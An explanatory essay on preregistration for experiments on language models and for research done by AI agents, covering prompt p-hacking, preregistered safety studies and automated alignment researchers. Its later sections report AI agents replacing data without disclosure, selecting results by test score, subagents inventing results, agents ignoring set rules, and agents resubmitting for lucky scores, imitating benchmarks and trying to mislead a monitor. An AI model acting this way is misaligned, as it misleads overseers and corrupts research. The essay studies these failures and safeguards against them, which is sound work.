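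The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. Three of the teams that wrote them gave talks at a second workshop in December 2021, which also included a panel on the first authors' experience. *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists no later edition.

Preregistration was still rare in natural language processing in 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it, two of which had registered a study of their own. The paper proposes questions for a plan to answer, such as which data the researchers will use, how they will split the data and how they will measure the quality of the output. Researchers studying a system's errors should also write down which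 errors they expect, because their expectations affect where they look.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), by Hofman and colleagues, proposes preregistering in two steps. The researcher first describes the problem and the goal, before seeing any results from a model. She then trains and compares models as usual, and may revise her earlier answers if she reports the changes. Before using the test set, she fills in a second form that fixes the final model.

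Some researchers have preregistered experiments on chatbots. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes experiments on ChatGPT and an open model, Vicuna, with all materials and analyses registered beforehand. But Vaccaro was still arguing for preregistration in 2026, in a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Cheap reruns and many defensible choices

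Vaccaro focuses mainly on experiments in which models replace human participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. She lists about 30 choices that a researcher can change after seeing results, including the model, the prompt (the text the model receives), memory settings, the number of retries and the rules for reading the model's answers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether chatbots abandon correct answers when the user objects. She could defend any of these options:

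| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Three widely used chatbots |
| Prompt | Four wordings of the user's objection |
| Temperature (how random the answers are) | Low or high |
| Unclear answers and refusals | Drop them, ask again, or count them as unchanged |
| Reading the answers | Match keywords, or have a second model judge |

That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 versions of the experiment. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who estimate that running an experiment on a model costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, the researcher could run all 144 versions in 72 minutes for $144 and publish the one she liked best.

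Vaccaro mainly argues that experiments on AI models are unusual in combining low cost with many choices. Psychologists also have many choices, but recruiting participants is expensive, so they can try fewer versions. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to choose. Experiments on models have neither limit, and published papers seldom show what the researchers tried first. A researcher who reports results from one model may have tested two others without saying so. Benchmarks probably leave more choice than Vaccaro suggests, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied at least 24-fold depending on how it scored cheating attempts.

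### An effect in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess higher than someone asked about 500. Vaccaro tested nine models with three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. These combine into 2,430 specifications.

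For each of the nine models, she calculated an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. By choosing which models to include, a researcher could therefore report that models are anchored as people are, that they are not anchored at all, or that the effect is reversed. The researcher could even claim that the effect holds across three models, because there are 84 ways to pick three out of nine.

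Only one of the six factors, the outlier rule, is a choice about analysis. The other five change the model or its input, and models may really differ in how they respond to an anchor, so the spread does not mean that the 2,430 results are equally good answers to one question. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. But the simulation shows that researchers may learn little about models in general from a plan with one model and one prompt, even if they follow it perfectly.

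### What the template asks for

Vaccaro's template requires the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the temperature and other settings, and the limits on length and retries. Researchers must also state the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will treat refusals. If another model scores the answers, they must specify that model's version and prompt in advance as well.

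The most distinctive requirement is that researchers disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before registering one is often sensible, but the researchers may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected result.

A researcher who wants to show that a finding holds across models or prompts must list in advance all the models or prompts she will test, and report the results for all of them. She can also adapt the design to pilot results if she writes the rule for doing so beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher adds 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of context if accuracy falls below 20%, and switches to harder questions if it exceeds 90%.

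Vaccaro overstates the evidence from psychology. She cites three comparisons to support her claim that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but one of them, a matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, found almost no difference in the share of positive results. Her argument from the arithmetic of 144 tries is stronger.

### Objections and replies

Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration helps when experiments are so cheap. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions of an experiment without reporting them. She adds that researchers who pool existing studies now register their plans too, although reanalysing old data costs almost nothing. Others say that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro answers that the code reproduces only the version the researcher chose, and that busy reviewers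 will not test the alternatives.

Both replies are sound. But because these experiments are easy to run, the researcher can instead run all 144 versions and report every result, which Vaccaro also recommends where feasible. The plan then needs to fix only the list of versions and the method of combining their results.

A more basic objection is that most work on models is exploratory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote Gelman and Loken, who wrote of their own applied research, "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." Vaccaro gives the usual reply, that researchers should label such work as exploratory and confirm surprising findings in a registered follow-up. This reply is more persuasive for AI models than for psychology, because a follow-up on a model may take an afternoon instead of months.

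Registration may also become a formality. A researcher can run many pilots and register only the version that worked, and readers must trust her to disclose the others. Some researchers call their work preregistered without using a registry. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes 10 hypotheses registered before scoring and 11 predictions registered before data collection, but without independent time stamps. The researchers disclose this and rely on reporting every outcome. Full reporting is valuable, but outsiders cannot verify when the researchers wrote the predictions.

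### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A provider may also update a model without renaming it, or withdraw it before the study ends. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) make use of this turnover. A researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the real test on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model had not been released when she registered the procedure, she cannot have tuned her prompt to it.

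Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. They ran 11 versions of each task on 20 models and counted a "hack" whenever a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model (74%) failed on the next model. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (73%) failed.

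Luck probably produced most of the diary hacks. A model that flipped a coin for each of 100 diaries would reach 53% almost a third of the time. By a rough count of the published results, 24% of all the usable diary results crossed the threshold, and 27% of the hacks crossed it again on the next model, so a version that had worked once was hardly more likely to work again than any other version was to work at all. Testing the hacks on new diaries would have exposed this as well as testing them on a new model did. For the reviews, 12% of all results crossed the threshold and 26% of the hacks crossed it again on the next model, so some prompts did have a lasting influence.

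The researchers also registered a test of their own on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 appeared. Of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, only one worked on Grok. They disclose in a footnote that the plan did not list GPT-5.4 among the earlier models. Using GPT-5.4 did not help their case, because none of the five hacks that worked on GPT-5.3 would have carried over to Grok. The result is still weak evidence because it covers only seven hacks and one new model.

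Someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. That is a minor delay when the model is only a tool for labelling data. But the method does not suit a safety researcher who wants to know whether one particular model deceives its users, because an experiment on its successor would study a different model.

### Preregistered safety studies

Preregistered studies of model safety still seem to be rare. The clearest examples date from 2026. There may be others, since no public registry collects them.

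*IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave important information out of medical answers. The researchers registered their plan before the main data collection and published a table comparing it with what they did, so readers can see that they departed from it substantially. They had planned to apply a structured evaluation to all 3,600 responses in the main run but applied it to only 245. They also used pilot data that the plan excluded and skipped a planned check of the structured evaluation against physicians' judgements.

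*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studies how test conditions affect safety scores. The researchers registered the second phase, but disclose that exploratory runs with 50 cases per condition had informed the hypotheses, which makes them less of a prediction. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports four studies of safety measures in groups of interacting models. The first was exploratory, and the researchers formed its hypotheses afterwards. The other three had registered plans, one of which the researchers updated twice because they had to substitute models.

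*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sets out a plan to study whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The plan fixes four hypotheses and a target of 480 items, but pilot data suggest that one comparison, on refusals, needs 884. The researchers say they will either add items or treat that result as suggestive, so the plan leaves that choice open.

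Studies of what models can do have similar gaps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the researchers disclosed that they had registered the study after seeing some of one model's scores. They also reported missing their target for agreement between raters.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The fullest record of preregistering experiments on AI models comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The OpenAI team wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies.

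The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The primary one was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They also predicted that the forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", conversations that had caused trouble before, and that no new type of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies. The plan fixed the categories of misbehaviour, the scoring rule, the statistical test and a two-week measurement period starting a week after release.

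The researchers submitted the plan on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but Thomas and colleagues date the release to 5 March. The difference hardly matters, because the measurement period had not begun. After the release, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and correcting these errors made their own method look worse.

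| Version of the forecasts | Better than the previous model's rates? | Better than the challenging prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | No (p = 0.64) | Not significantly (p = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April | Not significantly (p = 0.20) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | No (p = 0.66) | Yes (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the primary hypothesis has no support and that the second result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The primary hypothesis failed partly because many rates barely changed between models, so predicting no change was a good forecast. Their largest miss was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

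The audit found no new type of misbehaviour, as predicted. That conclusion assumes the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The evidence for this assumption is limited, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the audit detected in retrospect.

The abstract mentions the win over the challenging prompts but not the primary comparison, which appears in the main text and appendix. Medical researchers who checked papers against trial plans would recognise this pattern, although nothing here is hidden. The dated plan matters more than usual because the study used private ChatGPT conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it with different choices.

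## Research carried out by AI agents

In the experiments on models described so far, people chose the question and the analysis, and the model only supplied the data. An AI research agent makes most of these choices itself, so the person who signs the paper may never see the analyses the agent tried and dropped.

### Undisclosed data and selected results

On 6 May 2026 the computer scientist Nihar Shah told a conference on research integrity in Vancouver that two prominent AI agents had made up data and p-hacked. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the start of *Science*'s report, names them as Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. AI Scientist v2 had made headlines as the first AI system to get an original paper through peer review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a preprint by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), describes the research behind the talk more cautiously.

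Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that no agent could have seen it in training. A hidden rule determines whether each row of coloured shapes is accepted or rejected, and the agent must develop a program that predicts the result. To check whether agents had looked at the test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, respectively, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had seen the test labels.

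Neither agent peeked, but the researchers noticed that AI Scientist v2 had cut down the supplied data or generated its own in 5 of its 20 runs, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory also cut down or replaced the data in 2 of its 20 runs, once because, according to its log, a synthetic dataset would make training faster. Neither of the two resulting papers disclosed this, and AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

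The p-hacking took place in the step where each system scores its own experiments and decides which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, then swapped the test results so that the worst project had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst project before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing a project by its test score makes the reported score too high.

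Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets was usually arbitrary rather than self-serving. Asked to pick 4 of 20, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. When AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, 47% of the datasets it chose were in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it could not.

The news reports made stronger claims than the preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* says the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, whereas Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the agents deliberately misused metrics. Shah may have been describing a later version. The preprint first appeared in September 2025, but the Chinese version of the *Science* story, Jones (2026), *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, dates it to 20 December. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) does cite cases elsewhere, found by analysing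 agents' logs, in which agents generated placeholder data after a failed run and reported results as if the analysis had worked.

A registered plan would have exposed the replaced data if someone had compared the plan with the code. It would also have exposed the selection on test scores if it had required the agent to choose on validation data and run the test set once. It would not have helped with the choice of datasets, because Agent Laboratory chose them early and kept to them, so its plan and its paper would have agreed. Someone would have had to review the plan and ask why it used the first four datasets on a list.

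### Opposite conclusions from one health survey

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from a US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no correlation. Both could vary the weighting, exclusions, control variables and construction of the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

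Both agents succeeded. The first found that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent estimated a score 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.05 lower to 0.06 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's answer was mostly just less precise, which allowed it to report no evidence of a link. The first agent's effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Because the experiment was only two runs by agents that had been told what to find, it shows how easily an agent can reach a desired conclusion, not how often agents do so unprompted.

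A plan that fixed the weighting, exclusions, controls and score would have left each agent with one analysis. But this survey covers 2017–18 and its data are public, so an agent could run every version, pick one and register it the same afternoon, and the plan's date would not show that it came before the results. A convincing plan would have to name a later round of the survey.

Fa and Culjak instead propose that every claim based on an agent's analysis of existing data come with the agent's best attempts to refute it, because those attempts now take almost no effort. They would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They also suggest that journals require a runnable analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent use it to try to refute the main claim.

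POPPER, an agent system from 2025, designs one test after another to refute a hypothesis. Running many tests normally inflates the false-positive rate, but POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each new score keeps this property given the earlier results, the system can multiply the scores as it goes, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when there is no effect. The rule for combining the evidence is therefore fixed in advance even though the tests are not. POPPER works only on existing databases, and its creators report a case in which it found support for a false hypothesis.

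### Authors grade an agent's answer to their own question

The agents in these two studies had narrow tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. They asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, to grade the result as conference reviewers.

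The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personality traits of language models and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, additional computing power and open access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix. The researchers found some of the agents' ideas sensible, but the first paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the first, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few warning signals, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could exist.

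Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it for a weaker one. A small test is a poor reason to drop a hypothesis. With 20 cases per group, for example, a study misses a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

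The team read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Before the runs, 7 of 11 surveyed collaborators had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Recording these forecasts in advance kept the team from deciding later that the result had been obvious. The agents may have reported results more faithfully than those that Luo and colleagues tested because the model was newer, or because the researchers told the main agent to check its helpers' work.

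Reviewers of a registered report would have asked what the agent would conclude from a null result and how large an effect it could detect. Neither agent had a good answer. This review might have stopped the weak experiments, but it would not have given the agents better ideas. When the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding, but its experiments were still too small.

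A plan also does little to constrain an agent if no one else enforces it. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents rules on how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are publicly sceptical about rapid AI self-improvement. The team has released the reviews and much of the other material, and plans to test newer models on more papers. The result does not settle how good agents are at research, but the graders' main objections are specific enough for others to check.

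### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when a measure of success already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on the small model, saw the scores and tried again.

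The score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closes, as a percentage. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

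| What was fixed | By whom and when | What the agents could see |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five scored benchmarks per failure | Researchers, before the run | Names and starting scores, but no test questions |
| Formula for the score | Researchers, before the run | Each method's result |
| Limit on lost general ability | Researchers, before the run | Whether each method passed |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | Researchers, before the run | Nothing |
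| Written description of each method | The agent, before that method had a score | Everything, but it could not edit the text afterwards |

The procedure in the last row is close to preregistration. Before training, the agent writes a short paper without results that sets out the method, the reasons for trying it and the data. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, compares this paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ materially. The approval covers only that exact code, and the evaluator scores only approved code. These agents could not get a score without following this procedure, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study could ignore their rules.

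On the held-out benchmark, the method with the best score beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then chose among the leading methods by their scores on this benchmark. They acknowledge that this turned the benchmark into validation data, so they ran a further test that had played no part in the choice. The test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

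The limit on lost ability was weaker than it sounds because it treated a failure to prove harm as evidence of no harm. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so on tests of 200 or 300 questions a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed. If the methods did no real harm, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, the same as ten coin flips all landing heads. This calculation is rough because some of the ten share a starting model, but a real loss is by far the most likely explanation.

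The paper's abstract says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. Anthropic's summary omits that qualifier and says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". A caption in the Anthropic blog version of the report also omits it.

The comparison with people also needs care. The 28 researchers who proposed methods had up to eight hours each and could not revise after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. On deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the upward bias and the unequal conditions, and do not treat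 this as a direct comparison.

A second monitor checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) it confirmed. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the first monitor, with some attempts involving more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

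Banning resubmission does not prevent lucky results, because testing 150 slightly different methods also gives 150 chances for a good score by luck. The held-out benchmark and the audit protect the result better than the ban. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so nobody knows how many cheats it missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" because the model's misconduct still tends to show in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

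In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising directly for the Petri audit score, so Petri was not an independent check on the 65% as it had been for the earlier results.

### A hundred ideas, none of them true

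Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, all of them wrong, and tests each on a small pilot dataset without telling anyone. About five will look significant at the 5% threshold. The table shows what happens next under different rules, assuming the tests are independent.

| What the agent does | Expected false findings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the best pilot result as if it were the only one | 0.99 | 99.4% |
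| Registers the best idea and tests it once on fresh data | 0.05 | 5% |
| Registers all 100, tests each on fresh data and reports only the successes | 5 | 99.4% |
| Registers all 100 and requires p below 0.05% for each | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Testing on fresh data brings the error rate back to 5% even if researchers kept their pilots secret, unless the best pilot succeeded because of a flaw in the experiment, as could happen in parapsychology. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilots, which helps readers judge how widely a result applies but does not correct the error rate.

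Registering everything does not help if nobody counts the entries. Each of the five false findings would have its own dated plan, so a reader who checked one of them would find nothing wrong. Seeing all 100 entries would let the reader recognise five successes as what chance produces.

The 5% chance of a false positive also applies to each registered test, not to each agent. An agent that ran the whole cycle ten times a day, always with wrong ideas, would produce a properly registered false finding every two days on average. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, so running this many tests is affordable.

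### A thousand ideas, ten of them true

More realistically, suppose that an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, that 1% of them are true, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of passing a false hypothesis. Then 8 of the 10 true hypotheses pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones. Only about 14% of the agent's 58 or so findings are true, even though it followed every plan and reported every result.

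At a threshold of 0.1%, about one false hypothesis passes. But with the same amount of data, the chance of detecting a true effect falls from 80% to about 31%, so only about three of the ten true hypotheses pass instead of eight. Keeping the chance at 80% takes about 2.2 times as much data for every test.

| Rule | True findings | False findings | Share true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 8 | 50 | 14% | 1 |
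| 0.1% threshold, same data | 3 | 1 | 76% | 1 |
| 0.1% threshold, more data | 8 | 1 | 89% | 2.2 |
| 5% threshold, then every positive tested again on fresh data at 5% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 1.06 |

Repeating only the successful tests removes about 95% of the false findings. It requires only 6% more data because few hypotheses reach the second test. Someone other than the agent that ran the first test should run the second.

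The 1% is an assumption, and the share of findings that are right depends heavily on it. If half of the hypotheses were true, 400 true and 25 false ones would pass at the ordinary threshold, and 94% of the findings would be right. A careful researcher who tests only her best ideas may be closer to this case, but an agent that tests everything it can think of is probably closer to the 1%, so thresholds that worked reasonably well for human researchers may not suit agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same imbalance across the sciences, with agents making ideas abundant while laboratory tests remain slow and expensive.

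### Which safeguards carry over

The two calculations assume that the plan is real, the data are fresh and the number of tests is known. When an agent does the research, its own account of what it did is not enough to establish any of these.

The most obvious advantage agents have over people is that their work can be logged in full. Software can record every command an agent runs, whereas a psychologist's discarded analyses usually leave no trace. Luo and colleagues tested how much such logs help by asking a language model to find methodological faults in agents' projects, half of which had the fault it was looking for.

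| What the checking model read | Faults it caught | False alarms on sound projects |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, the logs and the code | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did little better than guessing. With the logs, if 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, it would catch 78 of them but wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of the papers it flagged would be faulty. That is good enough for choosing which papers a person should examine, but not for rejecting any. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, so natural ones may be harder or easier to find.

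How an agent keeps its records also affects how accurately others can check its claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had the same auditing agents check 50 claims from each of three research systems, one of which was the team's own. The auditors were less accurate on the two rival systems. One of these left only an unstructured folder of logs, code and figures, and some auditing models did much worse on those records. The team's stake in the comparison is a reason for caution.

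*RIDAR* (2026) uses a monitor that follows an agent's work during the run and reports violations as soon as it can establish them. The monitor's instructions are to judge each command by the purpose the agent stated when it began, not by the description it gave later, which applies the logic of preregistration to a single step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests keeping agents' full records at least temporarily so that others can look for incompetence or fraud.

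None of these checkers has been thoroughly tested. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), no known study compares the verdicts of such checkers, claim by claim, with the judgements of people who had not seen those verdicts. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

A log also covers only one run. A user could run the same agent 20 times, submit the one run that worked and attach its complete, accurate log. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers who test agents by submitting papers to conferences can similarly announce the acceptances and leave out the rejections. The count of attempts therefore has to come from someone every attempt must go through.

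Whoever holds the held-out data is well placed to count the tests an agent runs on it, because the agent cannot get a result without asking. In Chen and colleagues' system, a separate evaluator scored every method, so the researchers could report the total, 1,601. The operating system blocked the agent's access to the held-out data, so the restriction did not depend on the agent following an instruction. For sensitive records, Google DeepMind suggests learning from OpenSAFELY, a service that lets researchers analyse health data securely, and wants agents' access to be open to audit. The data holder must also limit the number of tests or keep the scores private, since an agent that sees many scores can tune its work to them.

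Automation could make the most difference in comparing plans with results. Checking one clinical trial against its plan took a trained person between one and seven hours, and at that rate Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods would have taken at least 1,600 hours and perhaps 11,000. Their monitor compared each method's description with its code before the method ran. Journals could automatically compare the registered plan, the logs and the finished paper, and have people examine only the mismatches. It is still unclear how well this works. Chen and colleagues tested removing the agents' shared forum, literature review or internet access, but those comparisons do not show how much cheating the monitor prevented.

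Stricter significance thresholds are the simplest measure to apply, but none of these studies tried them on agents' research. They don't protect against invented data or a faulty experiment, either of which can produce an arbitrarily small p-value.

### When nobody can write the criterion yet

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure, and warn that their results may not apply to work that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer). They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is dangerous in such areas because an agent's errors can get past flawed human judgement.

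Researchers can often set a criterion partway through exploratory work. A researcher who asks an agent to look through conversations for strange behaviour cannot say beforehand what it will find. Once it finds something, she can have it write a description precise enough for someone else to count cases, and then apply that description to new conversations. This takes few new conversations if the behaviour is common. If it occurs once in 100,000 replies, she needs about 300,000 new replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

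Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will show, using earlier generations as practice. Researchers could date and register such forecasts before the new system exists and score them afterwards.

Conceptual work is harder to judge by criteria fixed in advance, because a paper that defines deception, or argues that some training method is bound to fail, has no outcome to register. Mathematicians have a partial solution, since an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a computer can check it. But the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. If the theorem defines deception badly, a correct proof may not apply to real deception.

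For this kind of work, researchers can still decide in advance who will judge it, on what scale, and how many attempts the agent may make. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this by having the work judged by people who had spent months on the same question. Expert judgement is expensive and noisy, however. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

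AI reviewers would be cheaper, but nobody knows whether they can do the job. In the Kirgis study, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Both papers were bad, though, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a laboratory should test it on both strong and weak papers whose quality experts have already judged.

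Requiring a measurable criterion also has a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, scores on the chosen benchmarks held up or improved. In the separate audit, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. A laboratory that funded only work with a ready-made score would probably get many more fixes for known failures and learn less about failures that nobody has measured.
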